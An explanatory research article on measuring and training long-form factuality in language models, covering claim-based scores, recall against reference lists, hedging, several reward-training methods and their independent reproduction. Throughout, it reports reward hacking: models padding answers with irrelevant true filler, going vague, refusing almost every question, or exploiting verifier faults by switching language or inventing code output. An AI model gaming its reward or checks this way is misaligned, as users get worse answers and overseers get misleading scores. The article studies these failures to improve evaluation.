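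Suppose an answer contains four supported claims: that Ilves was a person, that she was a botanist, that she worked as a botanist, and that she was an Estonian botanist. Core would drop the first claim and keep only the last, since it implies the second and third.

The weights also stop a model from scoring well by asserting every possibility. If an answer says that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, one of the two claims must be true, so precision is 50%. Core instead keeps the combined claim that the coin landed both heads and tails, which is false, so the score is 0.

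In another test, Jiang and colleagues replaced about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies with false ones, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies had a higher FActScore than the originals, but they never scored higher when Core was used.

These results are convincing for the two tricks that Core targets, but the researchers say it won't stop every kind of misleading text. Core also relies on a model to decide whether one claim implies another, and that model can miss rewordings. Ordinary checkers already have this problem. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore counted "Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader" and the same sentence with "an" instead of "a" as two supported claims.

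### Filler, and claims that matter more than others

Core's basic version doesn't deal with filler claims. "Mosses have no true roots" doesn't follow from "Marta Ilves is a person", so it can pass the test for triviality. Jiang and colleagues therefore offer an optional setting that gives zero weight to any claim from a sentence that is irrelevant to the question. Other programs remove irrelevant claims before calculating the score.

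Filler appears in real answers too. When Amatya and colleagues asked one model about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, it replied that it might have no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the soil and the climate. VeriScore marked these claims about garden designers as supported. Among the models that wrote long answers, between 36% and 46% of each model's biographies contained at least one filler claim.

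Claims can also differ in how relevant they are, which a score that weights them equally ignores. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set of 6,733 questions with answers slightly changed to omit or falsify key information. Existing scores were insensitive to these changes. The paper's own set of measures, VITAL, which accounts for each claim's relevance and importance, detected the errors more reliably.

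Weighting a model's claims reduces how much filler can raise its score. But a key fact that the model leaves out isn't among those claims, so finding the omission requires a separate source for what the answer should contain.

### Checking against a list of what should be there

Recall can be measured directly if someone supplies a list of reference facts:

recall = reference facts that the answer covers ÷ all reference facts

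Padding then raises the score much less. Suppose the reference list for Ilves has ten facts and the original answer covers five. Adding seven facts about mosses raises precision from 0.71 to 0.86 but leaves recall at 0.5, so F1 rises only from 0.59 to 0.63. Correcting the two fabrications instead raises F1 to 0.82, if both corrected facts are on the list.

Making the list is difficult. Liu and colleagues used two methods for FactRBench, a set of 1,096 questions. For 649 questions taken from real chatbot conversations, they collected answers from four leading models and kept the claims that passed a check. For the other 447, which came from Reddit forums such as r/AskHistorians, they extracted facts from popular human answers. They left out questions such as which ten restaurants in Tokyo are best, because no complete list of facts is possible for them.

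Recall depends heavily on the choice of list. GPT-4o's recall was 77% on the chatbot questions and 17% on the Reddit ones, while its precision fell only from 85% to 81%. GPT-4o had helped to write the lists for the chatbot questions, which probably inflated its score. But Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model had not helped, and its recall fell too, from 67% to 17%. Liu and colleagues suggest that human answers are more diverse. A recall of 17% may mean that the model left out important facts, or that people on Reddit mentioned many things a good answer doesn't need.

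Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, deal with unequal facts by weighting them. Their program retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges near-duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them, in the simplest case by adding them:

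importance = (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + (salience − 1) ÷ 4

weighted recall = importance of the covered facts ÷ importance of all the facts

An invented list of three facts shows the effect.

| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilves was a botanist | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| She wrote *Mosses of the Baltic* | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| She edited a journal for two years | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |

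An answer that covers the first two facts has a weighted recall of 0.83, and one that covers the first and third has 0.61. Unweighted recall would be 0.67 for both.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of prompts and concluded that models score much higher on precision than on recall. That was true for biographies and for a mixed set of instructions, but on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall there (44.4%) and the lowest precision (28.6%), and it wrote about eight claims for every reference fact. Long answers can therefore still raise recall, because a model that makes more claims is likely to cover more of the reference facts.

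The absolute figures should be read with caution. Llama 3.1 8B's biographies had a precision of only 8.0% in this study, lower than Amatya and colleagues found with either web or Wikipedia evidence. The studies used biographies of different people, but the retrieved documents may also have covered little of what the biographies said. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that poor sources can also distort the reference list.

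A program with a good list of facts still has to recognise them when the answer words them differently. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives an example about influential European film directors. The answer calls Federico Fellini "Il Maestro", so a program that matches words would miss him. It would also give credit for Ingmar Bergman because the answer mentions a "Bergman Jr.", a different person.

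Giving a language model the full answer and the full list of reference facts at once causes other errors, such as matching a reference fact to itself. LongRecall splits both texts into facts and looks for likely matches, first by wording and then by meaning. A language model then decides whether the matching facts in the answer establish the reference fact.

It is hard to tell how well recall measures work in general. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) points out that existing benchmarks have no answers with correct labels for completeness, because their designers wanted to test models, not the measures. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) notes that a list of separate facts can't express their order or grouping, so an answer that gives every step of a procedure in the wrong order could still have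 full recall.

### Vague and hedged wording

A model can also avoid errors by being less specific. "Ilves received recognition for her work" is much less likely to be wrong than "Ilves won the 1987 Lindgren Medal". *Combining Vagueness Detection with Deep Learning to Identify Fake News* (2021) explains that a vague sentence is compatible with more possible states of the world, so people are more likely to judge it true. A vague sentence will probably pass if the extractor keeps it, and it won't lower precision if the extractor drops it as too vague to check.

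F1@K counts a vague claim that passes verification as much as a precise one, so it doesn't discourage vagueness. Core would remove only the emptiest claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) acknowledges that counting claims doesn't measure how informative they are. For that study, two people rated the level of detail in answers about 100 subjects. The paper describes vagueness as "not necessarily bad", since it can make a model more factual without making it refuse to answer.

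Vagueness is appropriate when it matches the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to *Mosses of the Baltic* having been published in 1974, 85% to between 1965 and 1975, and 99.9% to the twentieth century. "1974" is probably wrong, and "the twentieth century" tells the reader almost nothing. "Around 1970" is the most useful answer, but a score based only on precision, the share of claims that are correct, favours "the twentieth century".

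*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes making only the uncertain parts of a long answer less specific, instead of deleting them or refusing the whole request. Its example is Google's Bard chatbot, which claimed that the James Webb telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Saying that the telescope had photographed such planets would have kept the useful part and avoided the error. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) similarly argues that evaluations should make the trade-off between factuality and specificity explicit, and that current ones often overlook hedging and deliberate imprecision.

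Hedging keeps the detail but marks it as uncertain, as in "Ilves may have won the 1987 Lindgren Medal". An extractor could drop "may have", and the model would then lose points as if it had stated the win as fact. If the extractor keeps those words, the claim becomes almost impossible to refute, and a model could protect every guess the same way.

Hedges help readers only if they appear on the claims that are likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with people working alongside an AI system. When the researchers hedged exactly the statements that were wrong, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct statements barely changed. When the system hedged based on its own uncertainty, acceptance fell by 16 percentage points on the wrong statements it flagged and by 18 points on correct ones. Neither drop was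 statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that badly placed hedges can make people doubt correct statements as much as wrong ones.

Current models seem more likely to hedge too little than too much. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research in which models tended to answer decisively rather than express uncertainty. In another study it cites, models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

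## What have models learned when trained on these scores?

Researchers can train a model on a factuality score offline or online. In offline training, the model writes several answers to each question, a checker scores them, and the researchers store pairs of answers with different scores. The model then learns to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers, a checker scores each one, and every update makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Offline training needs far fewer checks, but the stored answers come from an earlier version of the model and don't show the mistakes it makes later. Online training covers those mistakes, but it also reinforces any trick that raises the score.

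Amatya and colleagues describe three early methods, all at least partly offline. FactTune ranks a model's own answers by FActScore and trains the model on pairs of them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. FLAME, from 2024, first trains the model to imitate examples. For questions that call for facts, it uses the model's own answers instead of human ones, because training on facts that a model doesn't know can teach it to make things up. FactAlign, also from 2024, labels each answer good or bad by comparing its F1@K with the model's own average, and labels single sentences too. It is partly online because it collects new answers between rounds of training.

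### Meta's online reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) present what they call the first online method for long answers. They began by testing reasoning models, which had a reputation for making more factual errors than ordinary ones. Across six sets of questions, DeepSeek-R1 had an average factual precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart. The researchers suspect the cause is training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the final result and nothing rewards getting other facts right.

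They report that their early rewards failed in two ways. When they rewarded only precision, the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. When they also rewarded detail, a model could do well with a detailed, precise answer that said almost nothing about what the user had asked. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", one model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

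The final reward has three terms:

reward = *F* ÷ (*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × *w*

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims, both counted by VeriScore. *w* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The judge is the untrained model, which also writes the reference answer. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

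The first term is close to factual precision. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids dividing by zero when an answer has no claims, and also penalizes very short answers. An answer with a single claim scores 0.50 if the claim is true, while an answer with 50 claims scores 0.98 if all are true. The first term gives these values for the Ilves answer.

| Version of the answer | *F* | *T* | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
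| As written | 5 | 7 | 0.63 |
| As written, plus seven filler claims | 12 | 14 | 0.80 |
| Both fabrications deleted | 5 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Both fabrications corrected | 7 | 7 | 0.88 |

Padding the answer with general facts about mosses raises the reward nearly as much as deleting both fabrications. The judge is meant to prevent this, but the researchers set μ to 0.1, so an answer that loses the comparison misses out on only 0.1, while the filler adds almost 0.18. The same filler would add less than 0.04 to an answer with ten true claims and no false ones. The reward therefore encourages padding most on questions like the one about Wildes, where the model knows little.

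The other obstacle was that VeriScore was slow, taking about two minutes per answer on average. The Meta team cut this to under five seconds by sending all the sentences of an answer to the claim extractor at once, running the searches in parallel, and verifying all the claims together. This required 32 high-end graphics processors dedicated to checking.

### Results on six benchmarks

Llama 4 wrote 7,000 realistic training questions. Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 of these and learned to imitate the most precise answer to each. It then trained on the other 4,000 questions, either online or with stored pairs. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks (LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography, Factory-Hard and FactBench-Hard). The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the untrained model's.

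| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitation only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then offline pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then online reward | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The online model's precision was 23.1 percentage points higher than the untrained model's, and it wrote 23% more supported claims. Precision rose by at least 19 points on every benchmark, but the increase in supported claims was much less even. Supported claims hardly changed on LongFact (36.8 to 37.2) but rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory-Hard, a collection of difficult questions. Factory-Hard was also the only benchmark on which the judge preferred the untrained model's answers more often. The paper doesn't count filler, so it's unclear how many of the new claims were relevant facts that the model had previously left out.

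In an example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model invented a founder and a figure for annual visits, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left all of this out. It also added vague sentences that are hard to get wrong, such as one about the hospital adapting to the needs of the city.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

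Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained further versions with some of the reward's terms switched off.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
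| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate. The researchers found that its answers inflated both precision and detail with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. This is reward hacking, or raising the reward in a way that doesn't serve its purpose. The model would have ranked best of the six on precision and the number of supported claims alone.

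The fourth row shows the paper's main model. Its λ is 0, so the published gains come from a reward with no separate term for detail.

The second row doesn't fit the claim that precision alone leads to much less detailed answers, because supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, although total claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1. The researchers may have seen short answers in earlier runs with a slightly different reward, since the extra 1 in the denominator already discourages short answers.

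These versions also allow a fairer comparison of online and offline training. For offline training, the researchers ranked stored pairs of answers by precision alone. They used only pairs of similar length, because otherwise the more precise answer tends to be shorter and the model learns to write less. The matching online run, which used only the precision term, beat the offline model by 1.9 points in precision and 5.7 points in win rate. Adding the judge to the reward raised the win rate by another 10.9 points, so most of that model's win-rate advantage over the offline model came from the change in reward rather than from training online.

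The researchers used VeriScore both to compute the reward and to test the final model. They ran it with different language models for training and testing, which makes it less likely that the trained model merely learned the quirks of one verifier. Because of the cost, they did not have people check the answers, and they acknowledge that training against one checking method may bias a model toward that method's quirks.

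### No credit for a partly correct answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, removed partial credit. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of web passages, and 0 if it finds one. The verifier reads the whole answer together with eight passages, without splitting the answer into claims. The researchers collected up to ten web pages for each question before training, so they didn't have to search during it. Scoring ran two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

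Suppose the passages say that *Mosses of the Baltic* appeared in 1969 and that a Finnish botanist won the 1987 Lindgren Medal. The Ilves answer then scores 0. The score stays at 0 if the model pads the answer with seven facts about mosses or corrects only the date. It rises to 1 once the model has corrected or deleted both fabrications.

The reward has other problems. The verifier's instructions allow claims that the passages don't mention, so the claim about the medal would pass if no passage covered it. An answer can also score 1 while saying little, as "Marta Ilves was a botanist" and "I don't know" both do. Longer answers have more chances to fail. If each claim has a 5% chance of contradicting a passage, independently of the others, an answer with five claims scores 1 about 77% of the time and one with 25 claims about 28% of the time.

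A second part of the training, the KL penalty, keeps the model from always writing one safe sentence. The penalty grows as the probabilities that the model gives to words move away from those of the original model, so a drastic change in style loses more reward than it gains. This effect depends heavily on the penalty's weight. In one test, the model wrote overly short, uninformative answers until the researchers tripled the weight.

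The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. In the AlpacaEval test, a judge model compares a model's answers to general instructions with a reference model's answers.

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Offline pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Online, quality judge only | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
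| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Online, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Both factuality rewards greatly reduced unsupported claims, but only Binary RAR did so without lowering AlpacaEval scores much. Training on a judge of general quality made long answers less accurate than before, so such a judge can't replace a factuality check.

Training with Binary RAR reduced the number of claims in biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims stayed almost the same (8.8 and 8.6). The model had learned to leave out claims that were probably wrong, but it had not learned new facts. On PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, its accuracy when it had to guess was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. When it could decline to answer, it did so for 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

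Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a continuous score, unlike a binary one, rewards padding and small changes in style. They tested three rewards between the two. The first gave 1 to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5, and it still lowered answer quality. The second was the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, and it led the model to make correct but less relevant statements. For the third, the verifier rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, and the model drifted toward the style that got high ratings. It seems necessary both to judge the whole answer and to give no partial credit.

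Two details make the comparison with VeriScore less decisive. The researchers seem to have used VeriScore alone as the reward, without the relevance judge that raised the win rate so much in Meta's experiments. They also stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of general skills, and some of the evidence that Binary RAR preserves those skills comes from the same tests.

### Moving the searches out of training

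*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* presents KLCF, a method that does all its searching before online training begins. Researchers at Baidu had the original model answer each question eight times, then split the answers into claims and checked them against a copy of Wikipedia. They turned the supported claims into a checklist for the question. They also used the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates how likely a claim is to be true without looking anything up.

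The reward then has three main parts. One is recall, with the checklist as the list of reference facts. The other two are:

checklist precision = checklist facts stated correctly ÷ (those stated correctly + those contradicted)

truthfulness = the small model's average score over all claims in the answer

A fact gets onto the checklist only if the original model wrote it at least once and Wikipedia supports it. The reward therefore encourages the model to reliably produce supported facts that it could already generate. In the best version, truthfulness had half the weight and the other two parts had a quarter each.

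With this mixture, Qwen2.5-14B's FActScore rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. On LongFact, recall rose from 0.61 to 0.78 and precision from 0.69 to 0.70. Training the same model online with FActScore as the factuality reward raised its FActScore to only 54.8% and left its recall on LongFact at 0.63.

The parts of the reward did badly when used separately. Training on truthfulness alone raised FActScore to 69.6%, but recall on a set of Wikipedia-based questions fell from 0.66 to 0.37. Training on only the two checklist parts barely changed FActScore (48.8%).

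Scoring an answer took about 2 seconds, compared with about 11 for FActScore or VeriScore on the same equipment. The preparation took 20 hours, but later training runs can reuse it.

The checklist solves part of the filler problem, since facts about mosses in general would not be on the list for Marta Ilves. But true filler could still raise the average truthfulness score, and the small model can score an invented medal only from what it learned in training. The method also can't reward a true fact that the original model never wrote or that Wikipedia lacks, such as Ilves's moss count. The researchers accept that limit because they want to train the model to express facts it has already learned, not to teach it new ones. They also concede that the original model's errors could carry over, although the Wikipedia check should remove some of them.

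### Learning from edited answers

Luo and colleagues label reasoning steps for reliability and use these labels for training instead of either online reward. GPT-5 makes the training examples by editing a model's answers to keep only what is based on steps labelled reliable. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the editing raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the edited answers contained no added content. The model learns to imitate the labelled reasoning and the edited answer, so it has no reward to exploit.

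The researchers compared this method with their own runs of Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward. The table gives F1@K, from 0 to 100, averaged over five question sets. "Labels" means the imitation training alone.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
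| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The labels did best with every model. The two rewards had almost no effect on the smaller Qwen models but added about 6.5 points for Llama.

Luo and colleagues' result for Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with the original Binary RAR paper, which reports that the share of unsupported claims in the model's biographies fell from 76.2% to 45.8% while the number of correct claims held steady. With *K* at 20, such a change would raise F1@K from roughly 0.31 to 0.48. In Luo and colleagues' run, the biography score went from 39.9 to 40.1. Different training questions or settings probably explain some of the discrepancy, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own.

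The new method's result also needs independent testing. GPT-5 edited the answers that the models learned from and ran VeriScore in the final evaluation, so the scores may favour the kind of wording that GPT-5 produces. The Qwen models' answers became 56–63% shorter, and the comparison doesn't separate filler from relevant claims.

### Repeating five methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to repeat several of these methods. They chose FLAME, FactAlign, Meta's method (which they call FactGRPO) and two that use short questions with known answers, KnowRL and FAITH. They first followed each paper's set-up as closely as the available code and data allowed, but could not fully reproduce any of the five.

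| Measure | Published change | Change in the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography FActScore compared with ordinary training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FactAlign retrained, F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FactGRPO, precision on general instructions | +19.5 | +2.8 |
| FAITH, precision averaged over four tests | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Some of the failures are only partial. FactAlign's released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points, and the failed retraining left out a set of general examples that the original had used. FLAME made answers more factual, as its paper reported. But a judge preferred its answers to those of a model given ordinary training only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the paper, which had claimed that FLAME made answers more factual without making them less helpful.

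KnowRL shows that a reward for declining can teach a model to refuse nearly every question. The reward is +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering gets an average reward of 3*p* − 1, which is less than the reward for declining whenever *p* is below two thirds. Declining is therefore nearly always the better choice on hard questions. Several runs ended with the model refusing 97–100% of questions, although a run with the paper's own settings and its preparatory imitation stage did not.

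The released KnowRL model scores higher on SimpleQA than the model it was trained from, and this gain reproduced (2.0% to 5.7%). However, the score leaves out refusals. The starting model declined 10% of the 500 questions and answered nine correctly, while the KnowRL model declined 93% and answered two correctly.

FAITH learned to answer in very few words because its training examples were short. Its average biography went from 274 words to 3.

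### One benchmark for all five

Amatya and colleagues compared the methods by training Llama 3.1 8B with each one and scoring the results in the same way. A language model then marked the claims that were irrelevant to the question, and the researchers recalculated precision without giving credit for those claims. "General" refers to AlpacaFact, a set of factual instructions from real users.

| Model | Biographies | Biographies, filtered | General | General, filtered |
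|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.618 | 0.491 |
| FLAME | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.621 | 0.500 |
| FactAlign | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.598 | 0.484 |
| KnowRL | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.582 | 0.471 |
| FactGRPO | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.624 | 0.471 |
| FAITH | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.101 | 0.097 |

No method gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. The only significant improvements were FAITH's filtered precision on biographies, which came from answers of about three words, and FactGRPO's small lead in filtered F1@K, which depended on the choice of *K*. Online and offline methods did about equally well. Most of the change in each model came from training it to imitate examples, and the next stage changed precision by less than three points.

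The imitation stage also made the model give more wrong answers on SimpleQA. The untrained model declined 81% of the questions and answered about 15% wrongly, while FactGRPO declined only 41% and answered 53% wrongly. Correct answers rose slightly, from 3.4% to 5.2%. The model already had nearly the same results before training with the online reward began, so the imitation examples caused the change and the reward did not correct it.

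### How much of it is filler?

For every model that wrote long answers, the relevance filter cut precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general instructions. The largest cut was to FactGRPO on general instructions, where it had the highest precision of all the models before filtering but was two points below the untrained model afterwards, though neither difference was significant. These cuts are upper limits, because the filter removed many claims that belonged in the answer. When two people checked the relevance labels, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones.

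The researchers found filler in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and the reward rose with the number of filler claims. In the first run, which had no relevance term, the model was asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin and gave facts about the Shaolin Temple in China. The first term of the reward was 0.84. For Alexandre Hohagen, it explained the origins of his first name and surname and received 0.75. A second run with the relevance term produced much the same results. The judge preferred the model's answers about a third of the time, so the relevance term, with its weight of 0.1, added only about 0.03 to the average reward.

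Amatya and colleagues conclude that the model can hack the reward in this way, and the formula and examples support this. However, this evidence doesn't show that training made filler more common. About two fifths of the biographies from methods that wrote long answers contained filler, and FactGRPO had the lowest rate among those methods. The untrained model's biographies averaged about 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims, compared with 1.1 for FactGRPO. On general instructions, the untrained model averaged 4.0 and FactGRPO 4.4. Llama already padded its answers when it knew little about the subject, and the reward didn't discourage this.

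### What the reproduction can't rule out

The reproduction of Meta's method ran for 400 steps, roughly a tenth of the published training of about 3,700. It trained only a small adapter, which is a set of parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed, whereas Meta trained the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, so the model had little chance to learn either better habits or tricks. Before evaluating the model, Amatya and colleagues predicted a gain far below the published one. They say the run tests a tenth of the training and not the method itself.

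The common benchmark has similar limits. It uses one model with 8 billion parameters and small adapters for every method. Each method was trained only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. The researchers also had to replace some materials that the original teams had not released. FLAME's examples included answers from an older and larger Llama model, although FLAME is meant to train a model on its own answers.

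The two papers together establish less than either abstract suggests. Meta's results show that a long training run can greatly raise a VeriScore-based measure while a judge still prefers the answers. Meta's tests with different reward terms show that the same measure can also rise while the answers get worse. The reproduction confirms that filler raises the final reward. Its short run with a small adapter did not reproduce the published gain, but that doesn't show that Meta's gain was false.

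Filler alone is unlikely to explain that gain. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer in Meta's results, and adding filler doesn't remove unsupported claims. To account for the whole rise in precision, filler would have to make up more than 17 of the trained model's 29 supported claims, even if the untrained model's answers contained none. In the reproduction, filler made up about a tenth of FactGRPO's supported claims in biographies and a quarter in answers to general instructions.

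The drop in unsupported claims is therefore the strongest sign that Meta's model learned something useful. Binary RAR had a similar effect on biographies, removing most of the false claims and keeping the true ones. But a model can also make fewer unsupported claims by replacing exact statements with vague ones, as the Bellevue answer partly does, and neither paper measures how often that happened. A full-length run with filler excluded from the score, and with people checking a sample of the answers, would show how much of the 23-point drop is a real improvement.

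## Could a factuality reward be made impossible to game?

A factuality reward would be impossible to game if every change that raised it also gave the reader better answers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalize this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, where they call a measured reward "unhackable" if raising its average can never lower the average of the true reward, which here is the value of the answers to the reader.

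Even a reward that ranks every answer correctly can be gamed. Suppose a model can write three biographies of Marta Ilves: a bad one, a decent one and an excellent one. The reader values them at 0, 6 and 10, and the reward scores them at 0, 9 and 10. A model that writes the excellent one 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time averages 8 on both scales. If training makes it always write the decent one, its average reward rises to 9, but the value to the reader falls to 6.

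Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model may mix answers in any proportions, a measured reward is unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling or one of the two is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls a standard that only a scaled copy of the true reward can meet "clearly too restrictive". Useful unhackable rewards always exist for a limited set of models, such as when a developer picks one of ten finished models, but a training run can move through a continuous range of mixtures.

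*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker standard. Under its definition, a reward that correlates with the true reward on the original model's behaviour is hackable if the model that maximises it scores lower on the true reward than the original model. Some factuality rewards seem to fail even this standard. When Chen and colleagues at Meta rewarded only precision and detail, a judge preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's.

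### What would have to be right

For a reward computed from separate claims, the strict definition breaks down into four conditions.

| Condition | Today | Could it be met? |
|---|---|---|
| The program finds every claim, including implied ones | Extractors drop conditions and causal links | Nearly, for plain statements of fact |
| Every verdict is correct | Verifiers make both kinds of error | Only where complete, reliable sources exist |
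| The evidence doesn't depend on the model | Often true of documents, less so of the verifier | Largely, with documents fixed before training |
| The program judges relevance and coverage correctly | Relevance labels are unreliable and reference lists incomplete | In closed tasks, such as listing the entries in a database |

Independent evidence is the easiest condition to meet. Chen and colleagues collected the web pages for Binary RAR, their all-or-nothing reward, before training began, so the model could not influence the pages. Retrieved evidence can still be contaminated, though, and a verifier trained on the same websites as the model may have learned the same misconceptions.

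Coverage, or how many of the relevant facts an answer includes, is the hardest part to measure. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* defines its goal using the set of all correct, relevant facts that a high-quality answer should contain. The paper calls this set "latent", meaning nobody can observe it directly, so its method trains on a substitute.

Meeting all four conditions would not solve the problem with the three biographies. The reward must also give each claim the right weight, and readers disagree about how much each claim matters. A historian may care most about the date of Ilves's book, while a student may care most about what the book says.

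### How a rare error becomes common

Online training reinforces answers that score above average, so a verifier's rare mistake can become common. Suppose a verifier accepts any claim that names an archive as its source, even if the archive doesn't exist, and one answer in 1,000 exploits this at the start. The error would barely affect the verifier's measured accuracy in a test before training. But if each round of training raises the odds of such an answer by 10%, half of all answers will use the trick after 73 rounds, and 95% after about 104.

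Random errors are much less dangerous, because the model can't learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty verifiers in training. They explain that random errors multiply the learning signal by 1 − *a* − *r*, where *a* is the rate of false acceptances and *r* the rate of false rejections. With rates of 23% and 12%, the signal would keep 65% of its strength, so learning would be slower but still in the right direction.

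Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of error on sums with decimals, where a program can determine the right answer. They trained two small models for 500 steps with faults added to the verifier. Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did a rule that rejected every correct answer written in English. Under that rule, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to write answers whose language the detector misidentified.

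False acceptances that followed a rule did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with an accurate verifier, 64.3% with one that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing "python". "Certainly" did limited harm because the model could add it to otherwise sound working. With "python", the model wrote code it could not run and then made up the output.

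A verifier's overall error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues compared two verifiers that accepted some wrong answers. One accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. The other accepted them on one side only, so it made strictly fewer errors, but training with it gave worse results because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

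Rare errors don't always spread, however. The researchers also tried rewarding various sequences of three word fragments. Sequences that were rare at the start and tended to appear in wrong answers became even rarer, because the model was also rewarded for correct answers, which seldom contained them. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model produces it often enough.

Naturally occurring errors in a reward may also be harder to exploit than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies coding tests that accept some wrong programs, which look like honest attempts. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but did not change accuracy on other problems, and that the errors did not spread over 800 steps.

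How much harm gaming does depends largely on whether the same trick works on many questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested this on mathematics problems by comparing the direction in which faulty labels would move a model with the direction in which correct labels would move it, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Reversing 20% of the labels at random left the value at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule based on response length cut it to 0.29, and reversing 31% by that rule would have moved the model slightly in the wrong direction.

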